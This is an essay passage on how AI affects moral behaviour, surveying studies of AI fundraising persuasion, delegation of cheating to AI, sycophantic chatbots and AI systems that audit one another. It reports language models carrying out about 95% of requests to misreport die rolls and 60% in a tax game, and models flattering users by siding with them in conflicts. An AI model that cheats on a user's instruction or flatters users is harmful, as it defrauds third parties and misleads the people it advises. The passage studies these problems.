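AI can influence what people do as well as what they think. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people in Britain talked to either an AI or one of 18 professional fundraisers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Waldvogel's *AI chatbot outperforms professional fundraisers in donation study* reports that the AI model Claude was nearly three times as effective as the fundraisers at getting donations.

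The advantage was smaller for written appeals. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) ran two experiments in which a total of 1,300 Americans read short posts asking for donations to real charities. Posts by AI raised slightly more money than posts by people. The human writers were students trained in behavioural science in one experiment and members of the public in the other. Participants had only ten cents to give, so the results may not apply to larger gifts.

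In a much larger study of 14,779 people, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots could get people to sign real petitions and donate money. But it found no sign that larger effects on attitudes went with larger effects on behaviour. The study also tested eight strategies designed to change behaviour, and all of them worked better than the best strategy for changing attitudes. This fits the philosophers' point that people can judge that they should do something without being motivated to do it. It also suggests that AI can do more than supply judgement, since chatbots can be used directly to get people to act.

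Sometimes people only need better judgement. In *Increasing the effectiveness of charitable giving with AI-generated persuasion*, 1,949 Americans divided $1 between their favourite charity and the Against Malaria Foundation, which is highly effective. Compared with a control conversation, a conversation with an AI that argued for the foundation raised donations to it by 45.9%, and a fixed message from an AI raised them by 28.7%. This shows that people who are already giving money away will listen to evidence about where it does the most good. The experiment didn't test whether AI made people more generous, because they had to give the whole $1 to one or both charities.

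None of these experiments shows a lasting change in character. Participants gave away small sums they had just received, soon after reading or hearing an appeal. A chatbot that can raise money for sick children could probably also raise it for a fraudster. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, argues that AI would be better than human teaching only if it made people more able to decide for themselves, instead of influencing their behaviour directly. By that standard, a very persuasive fundraising chatbot isn't a moral aid, even if the money it raises helps children.

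### Delegation makes cheating easier

Using AI can also make people behave worse. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked people to report ten die rolls and paid them the number they reported in cents for each roll, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a simple computer program do it for them.

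| Who reported the rolls | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A program that followed the participant's exact rules | about 75% |
| A program trained on examples the participant chose | about 50% |
| A program with a dial the participant set between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

To cheat with exact rules, participants had to write something like "if the die shows two, report six". When they had the dial, they could turn it towards profit and let the program misreport the rolls. Köbis and colleagues think the dial made cheating easier because people didn't have to see themselves as dishonest. The results were similar in a second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate.

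The 15% figure probably exaggerates the effect, because only one of the dial's seven settings, maximum accuracy, counted as honest. Someone who set the dial at random would have counted as dishonest six times out of seven. But the main findings held when the researchers analyzed the reported numbers instead of classifying people as honest or dishonest.

People did not seem to cheat more just because a machine was involved. When 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some dishonesty, with no clear difference between instructions for an AI and for another person. In a similar experiment about tax, participants asked for slightly more dishonesty from the AI than from a person.

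The responses of the AI and the people differed much more. Human assistants carried out only about 25–40% of requests to cheat as much as possible, even though they lost money by refusing. Language models carried out about 95% of such requests in the die game and 60% in the tax game, where cheating took money from the Red Cross. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and current models may refuse more often.

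Köbis and colleagues also tried warnings. A general reminder that dishonesty is unfair had little effect on three of the four models in the die game. An explicit ban on misreporting the rolls worked best, especially when it came at the end of the user's message. A company could add such bans automatically, but it would need a separate one for every kind of cheating it wanted to prevent. It might be easier to remove vague controls like the dial, so that anyone who wants an AI to cheat has to say so.

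### Chatbots that take the user's side

People also ask AI for advice about their relationships, and it often tells them what they want to hear. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* and found that the models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask if they were in the wrong. Forum members had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

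In another experiment, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives to a chatbot. Half talked to one that supported what they had done, and half to one that criticised it. Those who got support rated themselves 25% more in the right, and were 10% less willing to apologise or take other steps to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two experiments about imaginary conflicts, where willingness to make repairs fell by 28% and 21%. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 50% of those who had received flattering advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

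Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral chatbot, because they found that people often took neutral answers as approval. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference comes from flattery making people less willing to apologise and how much from criticism making them more willing. If criticism accounts for much of it, a frank chatbot could be quite a good moral aid. The main outcomes were also only intentions, which people may not act on.

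People liked the flattering chatbots better. They rated the advice 9–15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would come back. The Socratic assistant, whose purpose is to ask awkward questions, might do its users good and still lose them to a chatbot that told them they were right.

### Good results from ordinary people

Political thinkers have long looked for ways to get good results without relying on good motives. In a market, a selfish baker still has to make decent bread, because customers can go elsewhere. In court, two lawyers who both want to win will look for the flaws in each other's case, which helps a judge with no stake in the outcome. James Madison argued in 1788 that the parts of a government should be able to check one another, because nobody could count on its officials to be virtuous.

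Punishment works in a similar way. Suppose the factory manager gets a bonus of £100,000 if she pollutes the river, but loses the bonus and pays a fine if the regulator catches her. With a 10% chance of getting caught, the fine has to be more than £900,000 before pollution stops being profitable on average:

90% × £100,000 = 10% × £900,000

Few managers could pay such a fine. But if AI helped the regulator monitor the river and raised the chance of getting caught to 50%, a fine of just over £100,000 would be enough. AI could improve the manager's conduct without making her care about the river.

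However, incentives don't always reward good behavior. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will fix AI flattery, because users prefer it and it keeps them coming back. Competition gives people good bread because they can tell when bread is bad, but someone who is told they were right all along may not notice that the advice is bad.

### AI systems that check one another

Evans and colleagues would extend the institutional approach to societies of people and AI agents. Developers now train AI partly by having people judge its answers. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child, and don't think it can work for billions of agents. Human societies give people roles with rules attached, rather than depending on making each person virtuous. A courtroom works because everyone knows what a judge, a lawyer and a jury are supposed to do, whoever fills those roles.

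Governments could similarly use AI systems with explicit values, such as equal treatment and due process, to check other AI systems. A labour department's AI could examine whether a company's hiring software discriminates against some applicants, and a court's AI could examine whether the government's own risk assessments are constitutional. Companies' systems would check the government's in return, so that no single intelligence had to regulate itself. Evans and colleagues think that without such systems, regulators with spreadsheets would have to try to catch AI trading systems that collude in ways no person could follow.

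They are probably right that regulators will need AI. But a second AI auditor adds little if it misses the same violations as the first. If one auditor missed 10% of unlawful hiring programs, adding a second that also missed 10%, but independently, would cut this to 1%, while adding one that used the same model might catch nothing more. A government would therefore want auditors from different developers, and would have to test whether they made different mistakes.

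Checks also need to be enforceable. At the simulated mathematics conference, some AI agents noticed the cheating and objected, but they couldn't stop it. A labour department's AI would be just as ineffective if nobody had to act on its findings.

### Somebody has to refuse

A judge can hold office and still take bribes. Another official can prosecute the judge, and a third can watch the prosecutor, but the chain has to end with someone who does the job properly without the threat of punishment. People who report wrongdoing also have to act without that threat. An employee who tells the regulator that their company is polluting a river may lose their job, while most of the benefit goes to the people downstream.

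Good institutions therefore reduce the number of conscientious people a society needs, but not to zero. The experiments on cheating suggest that AI could replace some of these people. Suppose an official orders a false report that three subordinates must each help prepare, and each decides independently whether to obey. If each has a 40% chance of obeying, the official gets the report only 6% of the time. If the same official uses three AI agents instead, and each has a 95% chance of obeying, the official gets it 86% of the time.

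These percentages come from games played for small sums, so they are only illustrative. People who need their jobs may obey a real boss more than 40% of the time. Developers can also train AI to refuse dishonest orders, and may get it to do so more reliably than people. But whether such orders succeed in thousands of offices might then depend on the decisions of a few companies rather than the consciences of many employees, so a dishonest government would need to pressure far fewer people.

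### Can institutions keep up?

Institutions may also change too slowly. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on imaginary conflicts, participants judged situations in which GPT-4o had sided with the user. OpenAI released that model in May 2024, and the final version of the research appeared 22 months later, in March 2026. Cheng and colleagues recommend that regulators require companies to test models for flattery before release, but nobody yet regulates flattery as a distinct harm. If a rule took three years to write and pass, a company that released a new model every four months would release nine before the rule passed.

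Some institutions don't need to change each time the technology does. A law against fraud can apply whether the fraudster uses a letter, a telephone or an AI agent. Evans and colleagues also expect that technical rules for how agents delegate tasks and verify results may matter as much as laws, and developers can change such rules quickly. But the people who write these rules may have less reason than a legislature to consider everyone the rules affect.

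Another approach is to limit who can use the most dangerous abilities. In November 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available, but has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2.

Restricting access to the most capable model reduces the number of people with the means to cause a catastrophe, without changing anyone's motives. Someone who wants to attack a hospital's computers still wants to, but can't easily get the model's help. This approach works even if moral enhancement never does. However, some honest researchers will also go without the model's help, for example because they work alone and have no organisation to apply on their behalf.

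The protection is also partial and temporary. An approved organisation can have a dishonest employee, and a criminal might find a way around the safeguards in the public version. The best models that anyone can download are only some months behind the leading ones, so people may soon get similar abilities elsewhere. A delay of even a few months can help in cybersecurity, where defenders can use the time to find and repair flaws, but it helps less against a new disease.

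Restricted access also depends on the motives of the people who grant it. A company may lose a paying customer each time it refuses access, and a competitor with lower standards might accept that customer. A law could require all companies to apply the same standards, but somebody would have to be willing to enforce it.
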